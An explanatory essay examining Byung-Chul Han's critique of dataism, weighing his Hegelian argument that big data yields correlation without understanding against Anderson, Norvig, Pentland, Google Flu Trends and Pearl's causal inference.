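# Byung-Chul Han's critique of dataism: big data as correlation without understanding

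## The claim that enough data makes theory unnecessary

Dataism is the belief that whatever can be measured should be, and that enough data gives reliable knowledge without a theory of why things behave as they do. The belief spread between about 2008 and 2014, when technology companies were learning to predict what people would click or buy from records of their past clicks and purchases. Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who writes in German, has attacked it in several short books. He argues that big data reveals regularities but provides no understanding, and that faith in big data is a second Enlightenment that has turned into an ideology.

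Han, born in Seoul in 1959, moved to Germany in the 1980s, telling his parents that he would continue studying metallurgy. He took a doctorate at Freiburg in 1994 with a thesis on Martin Heidegger, according to the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Byung-Chul Han, Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities* (2025), and later taught in Basel, Karlsruhe and Berlin. Most of his thirty or so books are short essays for general readers. In *Byung-Chul Han*, Knepper, Stoneman and Wyllie (2024) report that some critics dismiss him as a pop philosopher because of this accessible style, and concede that his "penchant for overstatement" can reinforce that criticism. The four books relevant here are *Psychopolitics* (2014, in English 2017), *Non-things* and *Infocracy* (both 2021, in English 2022) and *The Crisis of Narration* (2023, in English 2024).

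### Big data and correlation

Big data meant very large collections of recorded behaviour and measurements, which people searched by computer for patterns. In *The Rise of Big Data*, an essay adapted in 2013 from their book *Big Data*, Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger gave as much weight to "datafication" as to size. Datafication means expressing as numbers things that nobody had ever quantified. One of their examples is Shigeomi Koshimizu, a professor in Tokyo who measured how people sit. His team put sensors at 360 points in a car seat and scored the pressure at each. In a trial, the system told a handful of people apart with 98 percent accuracy, and Koshimizu wanted to use it against car thieves.

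Computers first find correlations in such collections, meaning that when A changes, B tends to change too, whatever the reason. Analysts in the New York mayor's office found that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 buildings with a permit has a severe fire over five years, compared with 3 in 100 without one. A fire inspector who has time to visit only one building should choose one without a permit, even if she doesn't know why the risks differ. Perhaps owners who pay for a façade also pay for wiring. But the figures don't show whether issuing more permits would prevent any fires.

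### Anderson's argument

The boldest statement of dataism was *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), written by the editor in chief of *Wired* magazine. It started from the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Anderson argued that people put up with wrong models, from the equations of cosmology to theories of human behaviour, because they had nothing better, and that Google now had something better. Google ranked web pages using statistics on the links leading to them, and nobody at the company had to know what made one page better than another. "No semantic or causal analysis is required," Anderson wrote. He said Google could likewise translate languages without knowing them, and match advertisements to pages without any assumptions about either.

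(There is an assumption in the ranking all the same: that people tend to link to pages they find worth reading. It is a modest piece of theory about human behaviour, and the method would fail without it.)

Anderson then extended his argument from web pages to people. "Who knows why people do what they do?" he asked. The point, he wrote, is that they do it and that companies can track it with great precision. He claimed that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," so linguistics, sociology and psychology could all be discarded.

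But his main target was natural science. Scientists learn that a correlation between X and Y may be coincidence, and that they must find the mechanism connecting them before drawing conclusions. Anderson replied that the mechanisms keep getting worse. Newton's physics turned out to be a crude approximation, and quantum mechanics is no doubt a caricature too. Physicists have drifted into speculation about grand unified models because they cannot run the experiments that would refute them. In biology, the schoolbook account of dominant and recessive genes has proved even more simplified than Newton's laws. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), he argued, researchers can stop looking for models, feed the numbers to large computers and say "Correlation is enough."

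The physics example is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Physicists who cannot run their experiments lack data, and they want it to test their models.

Anderson's best practical case was the geneticist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA of whole ecosystems, first from seawater in 2003 and then from air in 2005. Venter discovered thousands of unknown species this way. He could not say what they looked like or how they lived, but inferred that each was new because its DNA sequence was unlike any other in the database. These were real discoveries, made without testing a hypothesis about a particular bacterium. Still, inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence depends on a theory of how DNA differs within and between species. So does guessing that an organism lives on sunlight because its sequence resembles that of a known organism that does. Anderson nevertheless drew a general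 conclusion: "Correlation supersedes causation, and science can advance even without coherent models".

Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as telling a conference: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig responded in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." He recalls that the magazine's fact-checkers asked him about a similar sentence before publication, and that he answered with Box's original wording. He had argued that if any model will be wrong anyway, one might let a computer learn a model quickly from data instead of having a person derive it laboriously, which saves labour but still produces a model.

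Norvig argues that predicting from data still requires theory. If a coin comes up heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, one can predict about an even chance of heads on the next flip, but only on the theory that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin. A program that learns to correct spelling from data also starts from the assumptions that one can model text as a sequence in which each word depends on the few before it, that word frequencies hold steady, and that small slips are more likely than large ones. Norvig concedes to Anderson that messy domains full of unpredictable people may have no law as short as F = ma, and that where data are dense, predicting from the nearest recorded cases can be better than fitting a simple formula. But he regards all this as theory "expanding into new forms".

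It is reasonable to doubt that Anderson believed the strong version of his thesis, but he published that version, and it is the one Han answers. Norvig says that he asked Anderson about the article at Google later that summer, and that Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction." Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, quotes the essay as republished on the website Edge, where the subtitle had become a question. Neither is a retraction. The remark comes second-hand from Norvig, who had a grievance, and an editor may have added the question mark.

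### Knowing what instead of why

Five years later, Kenneth Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a more careful case. They describe three changes in how people handle data, each of which makes the next easier.

In "The Rise of Big Data" (2013), Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger describe three changes in how people use data. The first is using all the data instead of a sample. A random sample of several hundred voters predicts an election well enough, but it may include only a couple of university-educated, single Asian American women under 30, too few to predict how that group will vote. With all the data, an analyst can examine any subgroup without choosing it in advance. The second change is accepting errors in the data, which its volume makes tolerable. IBM's translation system of the 1990s learned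 from clean Canadian parliamentary transcripts; Google's learned from billions of untidy pages and did better. The third is that people can often do without causes. Big data, they write, "helps answer what, not why, and often that's good enough."

Their examples are good ones. The delivery company UPS puts sensors on its vehicles to pick up patterns of heat and vibration that in the past went with the failure of a part, and replaces the part before it breaks. Researchers in Canada track 16 vital signs of premature babies, more than 1,000 data points a second, to catch infections before a doctor could see them. In New York, 200 inspectors faced 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings. The mayor's analysts joined the records of 19 city agencies on all 900,000 buildings (tax liens, rodent complaints, ambulance visits) and compared them with five years of fires. Inspectors had been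 issuing orders to vacate on 13 percent of their visits; with the new ranking the figure rose to 70 percent. (The pair's most famous case, Google's tracking of influenza through search terms, later failed.)

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also prefer correlations for a reason other than convenience. Causes are hard to establish, and people see them where there are none, so a confident explanation may be worth less than an observed correlation. In their book, they go further and treat the old search for reasons as a product of the shortage of data. That seems too strong, because someone with complete records of every fire in New York would still want to know what starts them.

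In the essay, the two more or less agree. Knowing causes is "desirable", they write; UPS can use the sensor readings to investigate what is wrong with a vehicle, and doctors might in time learn from the babies' records what causes the infections. They also warn against trusting figures too far, citing Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Big data, they write, is "meant to inform, rather than explain". They see a role for both correlation and causal explanation, with correlation often coming first and sometimes being enough for a decision.

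### Social physics

Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the idea from fire inspections to the running of whole societies. In *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data*, Pentland (2012) says that the valuable data are the "breadcrumbs" people leave in phone and credit card records as they move about and spend money. He says these records show who people are, while their Facebook posts show what they would like others to think. He also argues that because people pick up habits from those around them, an analyst who knows some of a person's behaviour can infer much of the rest by comparing that person with their crowd, including whether they are likely to repay a loan or develop diabetes.

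Pentland calls the resulting science social physics. He says Adam Smith and Karl Marx "had only half the answers" because they reasoned about markets and classes, which are averages. In his view, events like the Arab Spring arise from patterns among millions of individual dealings that researchers can now observe. He hopes to see influenza spread from person to person and stop it, to design cities that use less energy, and to build governments that do not get "mired in inaction". Seth Fletcher, an editor at *Scientific American*, quotes him on the prospect of a "God's-eye view of humanity", which Pentland admits is a little scary.

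Pentland's book *Social Physics* (2014) describes how the steering might work. In *Big data and the limits of social engineering*, a post on his blog Rough Type, Nicholas Carr recounts that Pentland's group hung electronic badges on employees to record whom they talked to and in what tone of voice. At a bank's call centre, the researchers found that changing the coffee break schedule was enough to raise productivity. Pentland proposes to do the same for communities, with small rewards that work through peer pressure. Carr objects that money and prejudice have helped to shape the peer groups and their norms over time, so a model that takes them as given will lead planners to "optimize the status quo rather than challenge it."

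This is dataism as a programme of government, and in *Infocracia*, the Spanish edition of *Infocracy*, Han calls Pentland a staunch dataist because of it. Pentland's view of theory, however, is nearly the opposite of Anderson's. He warns that in a very large data set almost any question gets a statistically significant answer. An analyst might find that people who drive to work are more likely to catch flu on Mondays, without knowing whether the link is causal or accidental. Pentland therefore wants more real-world experiments to test causes, and managers who understand the connections they act on. According to Carr, Pentland promises "a causal theory of social structure" in the book.

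### Three claims under one name

David Brooks introduced the word "dataism", which he spelled "data-ism", in "The Philosophy of Data", a *New York Times* column of February 2013. He called data-ism the rising philosophy of the day. Its assumptions, he wrote, were that everything measurable should be measured, that data are "a transparent and reliable lens" for filtering out emotion and ideology, and that data will let people foretell the future. Brooks was skeptical and left open whether data would improve decisions about the future. But he praised data for correcting intuition, citing a finding that a candidate who ran 1,000 more advertisements than an opponent in a county gained only 0.19 percent of the vote.

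Brooks's list and Anderson's essay together contain three claims that people often run together, and they need different answers.

Prediction can succeed without explanation, as the New York inspections show. Everyone discussed so far accepts this, including Norvig and Brooks.

Finding useful regularities in data does not by itself make explanation unnecessary, since a regularity good enough for choosing which building to inspect may be useless for deciding how to build one. Only Anderson claims that explanation is unnecessary in general. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger claim this for many practical decisions, which is much more defensible, while Pentland and Norvig reject it.

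Hardly anyone in this group says outright that data are free of ideology. Anderson comes close when he says that the numbers speak for themselves, but he never raises the subject of ideology. Pentland also comes close when he dismisses political classes as "oversimplified stereotypes", yet he says that whom a data-driven society should serve is a question of values that people have to debate. Brooks reports the claim as other people's assumption, and within weeks he was arguing against it. The Stopped Clock's *David Brooks Discovers ST:TNG?* (2013) lists the points of his follow-up column, including that data obscure values because they look disinterested, while value choices shape how people construct and interpret them. In *What You'll Do Next*, Brooks (2013) added that most advocates understand data to be "a tool, not a worldview", and worried about a mindset that replaces narrative with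 the empirical.

That last worry is nearly Han's own, so his treatment of Brooks is odd. In *Psychopolitics*, Han (2017) takes the word "dataism" from Brooks and calls his column as "prophetic" as Anderson's essay. He quotes Brooks's list of assumptions but omits his admission of scepticism, then adds a sentence from the end of the column about the "wonderful ways" in which data help us understand the present and the past, stopping just before "We'll see." A reader of *Psychopolitics* would take Brooks for a believer. The misreading does not weaken Han's case against the belief, but correcting it leaves Anderson as the only one of Han's named opponents who argued in print that science could do without theory.

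## Han's argument: a second Enlightenment that comprehends nothing

Han first answered Anderson in *The Agony of Eros*, a short book on love published in German in 2012. Its closing chapter, "The End of Theory", takes its title from Anderson's essay. In it, Han complains that Anderson treats a theory as merely a model to test by experiment. Han has in mind theories such as Plato's doctrine of Ideas or Hegel's account of Spirit (*Geist*), Hegel's word for thinking that gathers parts into a meaningful whole. He calls theory in this sense a highly selective narration and argues that no data analysis could replace it, because it determines in advance what counts and what does not.

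Han has a point. Before the New York analysts could rank buildings by fire risk, they had to decide which facts about a building were worth collecting, which they could not learn from the records. But this does not refute most of Anderson's essay. Anderson wanted to do without models in fields like genetics and sociology, not theories like Plato's. If data can replace all theories except those as grand as Plato's, it may replace a theory of how influenza spreads. Two years later, in *Psychopolitics*, Han argued that even a perfect correlation does not explain why two things go together, which would apply to influenza too.

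### The second Enlightenment

The "Big Data" chapter of *Psychopolitics* begins by comparing two Enlightenments. In the first, Han writes, people expected statistics to free knowledge from myth. Voltaire wanted a new kind of history without the old superstitions, and recommended statistics to anyone who reads history "as a citizen and as a philosopher". Han takes this from the literary scholar Rüdiger Campe, who says that Voltaire distrusted every history that existed only as a story. In the second Enlightenment, transparency replaces reason. Its adherents regard intuition as a stopgap for missing data and suspect that theory is ideology.

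Han then turns to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which the Frankfurt School philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer wrote in exile in the 1940s. They argued that the effort to destroy myth had produced a mythology of its own. In Han's version, the first Enlightenment repressed imagination, the body and desire in the name of reason, and so turned into barbarism. He quotes their line "False clarity is only another name for myth" and adds that Adorno would say the same of transparency today. Han argues that dataism is itself an ideology, although dataists think they have left ideology behind, and that it leads to "the barbarism of data". He therefore calls for a third Enlightenment, which would show how the digital one became a new kind of servitude, but he doesn't develop the idea further.

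This is an analogy, but Han treats it as a proof. He first writes that the old dialectic "threatens" to repeat itself, then a few sentences later that it is already doing so, without offering any evidence in between. He could have made a better argument from his own claim that the imperative of the second Enlightenment is that everything must become data. Data cannot show that this imperative is right, because it concerns what people ought to do. So anyone who accepts it and claims to have no ideology is mistaken. This argument shows that dataism is an ideology, but not that it is barbarism.

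In the eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot wrote a treatise on the regular surplus of boys among British births and called it *An Argument for Divine Providence*. Han reports that philosophers saw the hand of God in the figures and found in them a further reason to justify war. He cites this only to show how excited people once were about statistics, but it is also an example of the reversal his thesis needs. Voltaire hoped statistics would drive out superstition, but Arbuthnot and these philosophers used them as evidence of God's plan.

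Some of the other steps in Han's argument are puns, and nothing else in the chapter depends on them. "Dataism" sounds like "Dadaism", the art movement that emptied language of sense, and Han concludes that dataists renounce meaning as well. He also plays on *digitus*, the Latin word for finger, to suggest that data have become a sexual fetish.

### Correlation, cause, reciprocity, Concept

In his central argument, Han ranks kinds of knowledge in an order he attributes to Hegel's logic. The lowest is correlation, where A often occurs together with B. Next comes causality, where A necessarily brings about B, and then reciprocity, where A and B condition each other. The highest is the Concept (*Begriff*), a larger whole, C, that explains why A and B belong together. Only someone who grasps C comprehends (*begreift*) A and B. Big data supplies correlations, so Han says that nobody comprehends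 anything with it.

Han sets out this argument using letters, such as A and B, as placeholders. He quotes from section 156 of Hegel's *Encyclopedia Logic* but leaves out the example that follows, about the customs and constitution of the Spartans, which makes the argument much easier to judge.

An invented example illustrates correlation, the lowest level of knowledge in Han's account. A historian has records of a hundred Greek cities and finds that those where boys train for war from childhood usually have constitutions that give great power to a few elders. She can now guess a city's constitution from its customs, but she has no idea why the guess works.

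Next she asks which caused the other, the Spartans' customs or their constitution. Hegel observes that historians who start with this question tend to end up answering "both". A harsh upbringing makes citizens who will put up with harsh laws, and the laws prescribe the upbringing. Hegel grants that this is "in a way correct", but the historian has now explained each thing by the other and understands neither. She will be satisfied, he says, only when she sees that both, along with everything else in Spartan life and history, are founded in one Concept ("notion" in the older English translation).

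Hegel does not say what the Concept of Sparta is. It may be that the Spartans were a small body of citizens who lived off a much larger subject population, the helots, and had to be ready at any moment to put down a revolt. That would explain both the training and the elders. But this is a common cause of the customs and the constitution, and Hegel wants something more. A cause is separate from its effects, whereas the Concept, in a line Han quotes, "dwells within the things themselves". Perhaps Hegel would have accepted the idea of a state in which the individual exists only as part of the whole. Historians can check the helot explanation against other Greek states with subject populations, but it is hard to say what evidence they would look for to check this idea.

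Hegel's sequence runs from substance through causality and reciprocity to the Concept, and he gives the same order in the *Science of Logic*. Correlation is not one of the levels. The English translation of the *Encyclopedia Logic* does call causality a "correlation", but the word there just means a relation. Han replaces substance with statistical correlation. He is careful at first, saying that one may "also" read the *Logic* as a logic of knowledge, but he then presents correlation as its lowest level as if Hegel had put it there.

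A correlation does not show why something happens, and we don't need Hegel to see this. But the step Han adds, from correlation to cause, does not follow in the way Hegel's own steps are meant to. For Hegel, a cause is a cause only if it has an effect, and whatever it acts on also acts back, so anyone who thinks causality through arrives at reciprocity. Thinking through a correlation between A and B does not lead to a cause in the same way, because both may depend on some third thing. The historian would need more evidence, or some assumptions about Greek cities, to infer a cause.

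A bigger problem is that the ladder rules out much more than big data. Hegel says that people who stop at reciprocity leave matters "utterly incomprehensible". By this standard, a doctor who knows which bacterium causes an infection, and how the bacterium and the patient's immune system act on each other, has comprehended nothing either. The same is true of most medical knowledge, which is only a rung or two above big data.

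Han's conclusion is also stronger than his ladder of knowledge supports. He says that big data provides only "extremely rudimentary knowledge", but two sentences later he says that the absolute knowledge it seems to offer coincides with absolute ignorance. Rudimentary knowledge is still knowledge, as the New York fire inspections showed.

Hegel himself was more cautious about where to look for necessity. In section 145 he warns against trying to prove that things had to be as they are when they plainly came about partly by chance, giving language, law and art as examples. Han does not consider that there may be no Concept that explains why people who buy one product tend to buy a certain other one. If there is none, the regularity, with perhaps a few local causes, is all there is to know.

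### Counting and recounting

Han next argues that data pile up without ever coming to an end. He calls such knowledge additive, and contrasts it with knowledge that reaches a conclusion. The German word *Schluss* means both an ending and a logical inference, in particular a syllogism, such as "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal." Han says that for Hegel, a syllogism exists wherever the beginning and end of a process form a meaningful unity, not only in formal logic. Stories and rituals are therefore syllogisms. A theory is one too, because it takes in all its elements and comes to a close. A database is not, because one can always add another row. Han (2024) repeats this argument in *Theory as Narrative*, an extract from *The Crisis of Narration*.

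Han is right that a list differs from a story, and his example of memory illustrates this well. A timeline only lists events. A stored file comes back the same every time, but people rearrange their memories and forget some of them. Freud wrote to his friend Wilhelm Fliess that memory traces are rearranged from time to time to suit fresh circumstances.

But the step from stories to knowledge depends on the two meanings of *Schluss*. A story can be complete and still be false. Conspiracy theories have a beginning, an end and a place for every fact, and Han himself describes in *Infocracy* how online tribes hold on to a story that gives them an identity by ignoring whatever does not fit. He also says that an absolute conclusion rules out any further addition. In science that would be a defect, because a theory that allowed no new facts could never be corrected. Han is also wrong to call big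 data "purely additive". Storing records is additive, but an analyst who uses five years of fire records to rank buildings discards most of the detail.

Han's example is the Quantified Self, a movement of people who wear sensors and record their temperature, blood sugar, calories, movements, moods and sometimes their heart rate while they meditate. Their motto is "Self Knowledge through Numbers". Han replies that the figures, however many they collect, don't answer the question "Who am I?", because a sense of self comes from giving an account of oneself. As he puts it, "Counting is not recounting" (the German verbs are *zählen* and *erzählen*). He contrasts the trackers with people in antiquity who, as Michel Foucault described, took notes on themselves to reread later and wrote letters to help their friends. Those records served a search for truth and an ethics of the self, whereas Han considers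 self-tracking only self-surveillance.

This time Han's pun rests on an observation. A woman who has her pulse for every minute of the year she got divorced cannot learn from it whether the divorce was a mistake. But Han's claim is about what data and numbers can do "alone", and people who track themselves rarely leave the numbers uninterpreted. If she notices in her log that she sleeps badly before every visit to her parents, the figures have become part of her account of herself. The ancient notebooks were also just collections of entries until their owners reread them. People also track themselves for reasons other than self-knowledge, as someone with diabetes usually does when she records her blood sugar.

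### The event

Han ends the chapter by arguing that big data misses what happens only once. He goes back to Kant, who was struck in the eighteenth century by the annual tables of marriages. Each couple decides freely, yet in a large country the yearly totals are as regular as the weather, and Kant took this as a sign that nature was pursuing an aim of its own. The average horrified the Romantics. Nietzsche wrote that statistics proves there are laws in history, but that they only show how "disgustingly uniform" the masses are, and that they fail for great minds. Han agrees with Nietzsche. He says that data mining is statistics and calculates averages, while singular and unlikely events shape history. He concludes that big data is "blind to the event", and therefore "blind to the future too".

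Data mining can find outliers as well as averages. Venter's new species were outliers, and banks search their records for payments that look unlike the rest. Han could answer that these methods spot an oddity only after it has occurred. He could also cite Norvig's point that prediction assumes the future will be like the past. Following Foucault, Han defines an event as a break after which power has changed hands and people suddenly speak another language. A program trained on East German records up to the summer of 1989 would probably have failed to predict the fall of the Berlin Wall.

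But so did most people who had theories about East Germany. If an event defies all calculation and prediction, as Han says, then missing one is not a failing peculiar to data. He only asserts his other premise, that the future belongs to the unlikely, and it owes a good deal to Nietzsche's contempt for ordinary people. Yet an ageing population will shape a country's pensions for decades, and anyone can see that coming in the kind of tables Kant admired. Big data may well be unable to predict part of the future, but Han claims more than that. Yet elsewhere in the same book, he warns that big data is making the future calculable.

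He also suggests that data reduce the number of surprises. When everyone's behaviour is visible, he argues, people feel pressure to conform and deviate less. If that is right, predictions could improve simply because people have become more alike. The hypothesis is testable, but Han gives no evidence for it.

### Government without argument

In *Infocracy* Han turns the critique of dataism into a warning about democracy. The chapter "Digital Rationality" starts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a statement is rational if others can criticise it and the speaker can defend it with reasons, and that people learn by being corrected. Digital rationality, as Han calls it, needs no discussion. He says dataists regard debate as a slow and inefficient way to process information, and believe that computers can find solutions that benefit everyone and that the parties to a conflict would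 never have reached by themselves. Algorithms also correct their errors, but they do so by optimisation rather than in response to objections. Experts and computer scientists would replace politicians. Han calls the result infocracy, a digital "postdemocracy".

This connects fairly closely to Han's ladder of knowledge, although he does not spell out the link. An official who adopts a policy because of a correlation can say that it works but not why. Citizens who dislike the policy are then given no reasons they could dispute.

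Han prepared this step in *Psychopolitics* with a reading of Rousseau. Rousseau distinguished the will of all, the sum of what everybody privately wants, from the general will, what remains once the pluses and minuses cancel out. For example, in a village of ten households that needs a road, each household wants the road but also wants it to pass its own gate. The wishes about gates conflict and cancel out, leaving the shared wish for a road. Han stresses that this calculation is arithmetic, and that Rousseau wanted citizens to arrive at the general will without communicating. In *Infocracy*, he calls Rousseau the first dataist.

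The comparison with Rousseau is clever, and it shows that the wish to avoid debate is older than computers, but it leaves out an important difference. The dataist calculates from purchases and journeys, and the people who made them were not giving an opinion on anything. Someone who drives to work, for example, has not voted for a motorway. Rousseau's citizens know that they are being asked, and he wants each of them to form an opinion and state it. In the passage Han quotes, he objects to factions because a large one absorbs many small differences of opinion and presents its own view as everyone's.

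It is also unclear who these dataists are. Han often puts their forecasts in the conditional. He writes, for example, that dataists "would argue" that parties make sense only in societies with systemic inequality. He quotes no one who predicts the end of party democracy. Pentland fits part of Han's description, since he calls the individual as the basic unit of rationality a fiction, but he leaves questions of value to public debate.

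Reviewers have mostly focused on other arguments. Weber (2023), in *Regime de informação, dataísmo e niilismo*, summarises the chapter without objecting to it and saves his criticism for Han's views on fake news and nihilism. Sánchez Lorda (2026), in *Between Critique and Determinism*, finds Han's diagnosis timely but accuses him of a "deterministic view of digital subjects", in which people appear mainly as passive victims of algorithms. She points to Manuel Castells's work on how protesters in the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street organised online. She also complains that Han offers no empirical evidence and never says which model of democracy he has in mind. Weber in effect answers the last complaint by noting that Han's idea of democracy comes from Habermas and Hannah Arendt.

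*Infocracy* contains a partial reply to the charge of determinism. Han writes there that the decay of the public sphere is not a purely technical problem and that personalised search results play only a minimal part in it. He puts more weight on people's growing self-absorption and on globalisation, which dissolves the shared background that conversation needs. He says members of online tribes do come across facts that contradict their beliefs, but ignore them. Sánchez Lorda credits Han with the view that filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people only what they already like, are damaging democracy. But the passage she quotes is his summary of the activist Eli Pariser, and he goes on to disagree with it.

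Han does not blame technology alone, though he says that only the digital network created the conditions for infocracy. But Sánchez Lorda also complains that the people in Han's account never act, and it matters little to this complaint whether algorithms or narcissism hold them back. *Psychopolitics* does end with a figure who resists, the "idiot", who stays off the network and keeps silent. This may protect the idiot's freedom, but it does not help the public debate that Han wants to save.

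## Whether data can yield more than correlation

Statisticians and computer scientists have also attacked Anderson's essay. Most object that correlations found by trawling through data are often unreliable, whereas Han objects that even a reliable correlation explains nothing. The difference matters because there are methods for making correlations more reliable, and some of them can also identify causes.

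### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating the amount of flu in the United States from what people searched for. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms to find those whose past frequency best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. They chose 45 terms and used them to produce a new estimate every day.

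With so many candidates, some terms will match by luck. If only one unrelated term in a million happened to follow the flu figures, there would still be 50 false matches, more than the number of terms the service used. Other terms match because they are seasonal. Searches about high school basketball rise and fall with the flu because both happen in winter, and the engineers had to remove such terms by hand. They can't have removed them all, because the service completely missed the new flu strain that spread outside the usual season in 2009.

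Google revised the model that year, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimate was 130 percent too high at the peak of the winter of 2012–13. They suspected that changes to Google's search page were to blame. In 2011 Google had started suggesting further searches, so someone who looked up flu might go on to look up flu treatments. In 2012 it started offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in "fever" or "cough". Both changes would increase flu searches even if flu did not increase, and searches for treatments did rise and fall with the model's errors.

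Han could have used this case. An engineer who asked why people look up flu treatments would have realised that Google's own prompts were one reason, and would have expected the correlation to fail when the prompts changed. So explanations are useful even to someone who only wants predictions. But the method that predicted flu more accurately than Google used no deeper understanding of the disease. It projected the CDC's older figures forward, allowing for the season, and its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

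In *Twitter*, a short follow-up, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) add that such problems are not inherent to big data. Google's failure counts against Anderson but supports Han less, because Han's argument would apply just as well if Google had been right every week.

### Patterns that mean nothing

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) prove that every large enough database contains regularities, whatever the data are about. They use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much order is unavoidable.

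Suppose a weather diary records eight days as dry, wet, wet, dry, dry, wet, wet, dry. No three days with the same weather are evenly spaced, but the ninth day must complete such a trio. If it is dry, days 1, 5 and 9 are all dry, and if it is wet, days 3, 6 and 9 are all wet. Each of the 512 possible nine-day diaries contains a trio like this. Long enough diaries must contain longer sequences of evenly spaced days with the same weather, and a related theorem covers relations among any number of items in a database. These patterns come from the size of the diary alone, so they would appear even if someone had filled it in by tossing a coin, and they don't help forecast the tenth day.

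Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that most correlations are spurious in this sense. They count a string of digits as random if no program shorter than the string can produce it, and nearly all long strings come close to meeting this definition. The chance that a randomly chosen string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6 percent is less than 1 in 10<sup>82</sup>.

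This second argument is less convincing, because it treats all possible databases as equally likely. They take the figure of 13.6 percent from the average performance of the best compression software. If that software manages it on ordinary files, then ordinary files are nothing like random strings. The theorems show that big databases must contain some meaningless patterns, but not that most of the patterns an analyst finds are meaningless. She can also look for patterns in one half of her records and check them against the other half, where most of the lucky matches will fail. (Basketball would pass this test, since winter comes in both halves.)

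The two accept that a prediction may not need a reason, as long as the correlation lasts. But it is hard to tell whether a correlation will last, and knowing where it comes from helps a great deal.

### Choosing what to record

boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, deny Anderson's claim that the numbers speak for themselves. One of their examples is a strong correlation between an index of American share prices and butter production in Bangladesh, which David Leinweber found by data mining to show how easily it can be done. An investor who ignores the butter does so because she knows roughly what moves share prices. That knowledge is a theory, even if she has never written it down.

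Researchers also make theoretical choices before they look for a pattern. Those who work with social media posts first "clean" them by deciding what to count and what to ignore. Their sources also limit them. boyd and Crawford point out that Twitter and Facebook had very poor archives, so researchers tended to study reactions to a recent election or television finale instead of anything older. Even millions of posts may represent only the people who post.

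This supports Han's view of theory but undermines his account of dataism. He describes the second Enlightenment as the age of "purely data-driven knowledge", but there is no such knowledge if someone always has to choose what to record. Anderson claimed to have found it, and Han accepts the claim, though he is appalled by it. It would be more accurate to say that dataists have theories they haven't noticed or examined, which is another reason to call dataism an ideology.

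### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, also describes a ladder of knowledge. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he puts association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Someone with information from only one level can't answer questions at a higher one.

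Association is what Han calls correlation. Pearl writes it P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where we see x. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention is P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen. A Wall Street Journal essay about the ladder gives the example of an imaginary shop that has changed its toothpaste price only when competitors changed theirs. When the shop raises its price alone, customers who care about price go elsewhere, which its past sales gave no reason to expect. According to Pearl, nobody can work out the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data".

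In 1986, for example, British doctors compared the success of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better for both small and large stones, yet worse overall, because most of the patients who received it had large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

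A patient who wants to know which treatment to choose is asking about an intervention. Suppose that stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that nothing else affected both. Then she should compare patients with stones of the same size, weighting each group by its share of all patients. Pearl gives the formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y|x, z) P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is success and z is the size of the stone. Of the 700 patients, 357, or 51 percent, had small stones. If everyone had received treatment A, the expected success rate would be 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0, or about 83 percent, compared with about 78 percent for treatment B. So treatment A is better, and the overall figures are misleading.

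The same numbers could have come from a different study, in which doctors assign two drugs by tossing a coin and record the size of each patient's stone after a week on the drug. Drug B leaves 270 of its 350 patients with small stones, while drug A leaves only 87. Because drug B works partly by shrinking the stones, comparing patients whose stones ended up the same size would hide its main benefit. In this case the overall figures are the right ones to use, and drug B is better.

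The same eight numbers in the upper rows therefore support opposite decisions, and a million more patients in the same proportions wouldn't change that. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the size of the stone affected the treatment or the treatment affected the size. Pearl points out that the assumptions behind the first calculation can't be tested against the table, so the answer depends entirely on whether they are true. A trial that assigned the original treatments at random would remove most of the need for assumptions.

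Han is right, then, about raw correlation. But finding the causes took either some knowledge of how the doctors chose treatments or random assignment by coin toss, not a Hegelian Concept. Stone size even plays the role of C in Han's ladder, although Hegel would want more than a common cause. The patient doesn't need a Concept to choose her treatment, and Chinese doctors didn't need one to prevent smallpox. Calude and Longo recount that these doctors noticed that a mild case prevented severe illness and successfully tried inoculation on large numbers of people, centuries before anyone understood infection.

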